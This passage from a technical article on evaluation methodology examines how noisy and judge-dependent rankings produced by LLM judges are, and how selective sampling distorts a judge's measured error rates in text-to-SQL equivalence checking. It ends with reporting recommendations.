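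To find out where the uncertainty came from, Ayyagari simulated new rankings by randomly redrawing the benchmark's questions, the judge's runs, or both. Two neighbouring models counted as separable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in at least 95% of the simulations. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in each ten-model ranking were not separable.

| Judge and benchmark | Only questions redrawn | Only runs redrawn | Both redrawn |
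|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena-Hard | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Arena-Hard | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Arena-Hard | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Arena-Hard | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AlpacaEval 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AlpacaEval 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AlpacaEval 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Variation between runs could by itself leave up to four pairs unresolved, but it added at most one to those already unresolved because of question sampling. Even with a deterministic judge, more than half of the neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard would remain unresolved.

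Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about eight of the 45 model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in all ten Gemini runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

Similarly, when Dalerci and colleagues had judges from three developers score the same German texts, the spread between judges was two to four times the spread between runs of one judge. GPT-4o mini was the strictest on faithfulness, apparently because it accepted a causal link only if the source stated it explicitly. They recommend reading their rankings as broad tiers. In question answering, the top model was statistically tied with 15 of the other 38.

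Ayyagari proposes that anyone who publishes a ranking based on a judge should:

- run the judge at least five times and publish the verdicts from every run
- report how often verdicts change, with a confidence interval
- treat neighbours as tied if a paired test can't separate them
- use judges from at least two model families, or say that the result applies to one judge only.

Five runs are weak evidence about any single comparison, since a model that loses all five could still have up to about a 45% chance of winning. They also do little to make the ranking more certain, because much of its uncertainty comes from the questions. They are mainly useful for measuring how unstable the judge is, but Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the two parts of the variance. A team grading its own text-to-SQL system will often get more for its money from three runs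 and a larger set of questions.

### Why the sample matters

A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. In the production audit by Liu and colleagues, every judge had a lower kappa on a set of 234 queries, most of which GPT-4o mini had flagged, than on a set of 200 described as random.

| Judge | 234 queries, mostly flagged | 200 queries, described as random |
|---|---|---|
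| GPT-4o mini | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Differences in the mix of good and bad queries can change kappa, but they don't explain these gaps, because 18% of the queries in each sample were unfaithful. The flagged queries were probably harder for every judge. GPT-4o mini was at a further disadvantage because sampling from its own flags concentrates its false alarms.

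A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. A judge evaluates 1,000 pairs, 900 of which are equivalent. It wrongly rejects 90 of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepts 30 of the 100 non-equivalent ones. A reviewer then labels all 160 rejected pairs and 40 of the accepted ones, and finds that one of those 40 is not equivalent.

| | All 1,000 pairs | The reviewer's 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
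| False rejection rate | 10% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 1% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The verdicts are the same in both columns. A team that used the reviewer's error rates to correct a score would get a badly wrong result. Reviewing rejected pairs is a good way to discover why a judge fails, but estimating how often it fails requires a random sample or weights that correct for the selection.

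The 200 queries described as random may not have been drawn uniformly. Qwen rejected 40 of them (20%) but only 11.5% of the whole benchmark, and a uniform draw would very rarely differ by that much. The researchers may instead have fixed the number of queries with each verdict. They did weight the results by verdict when they estimated the benchmark's quality. Qwen had accepted 89.6% of 1,241 queries, and a tenth of its rejections appeared wrong when checked, which raised the estimate to 90.6%.

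### What a study should report

Anyone who publishes a score based on an equivalence judge should report:

- **Model version:** the exact version, the dates of the runs, and settings such as temperature and the limit on reasoning.
- **Full prompt:** every instruction and solved example, and what the judge saw of the schema and the query results.
- **Definition of equivalence:** semantic or practical, with the rules for NULLs, duplicates, row order and extra columns, and how any "minor difference" was counted.
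- **Runs:** the number per pair, how the study combined them, and what it did with missing verdicts.
- **Instability rate:** measured on the study's own pairs, along with the chance that two runs disagree.
- **Both error rates:** false acceptance and false rejection for each system compared, with confidence intervals, the number of labelled pairs, how the researchers chose them, and whether the published score is corrected.
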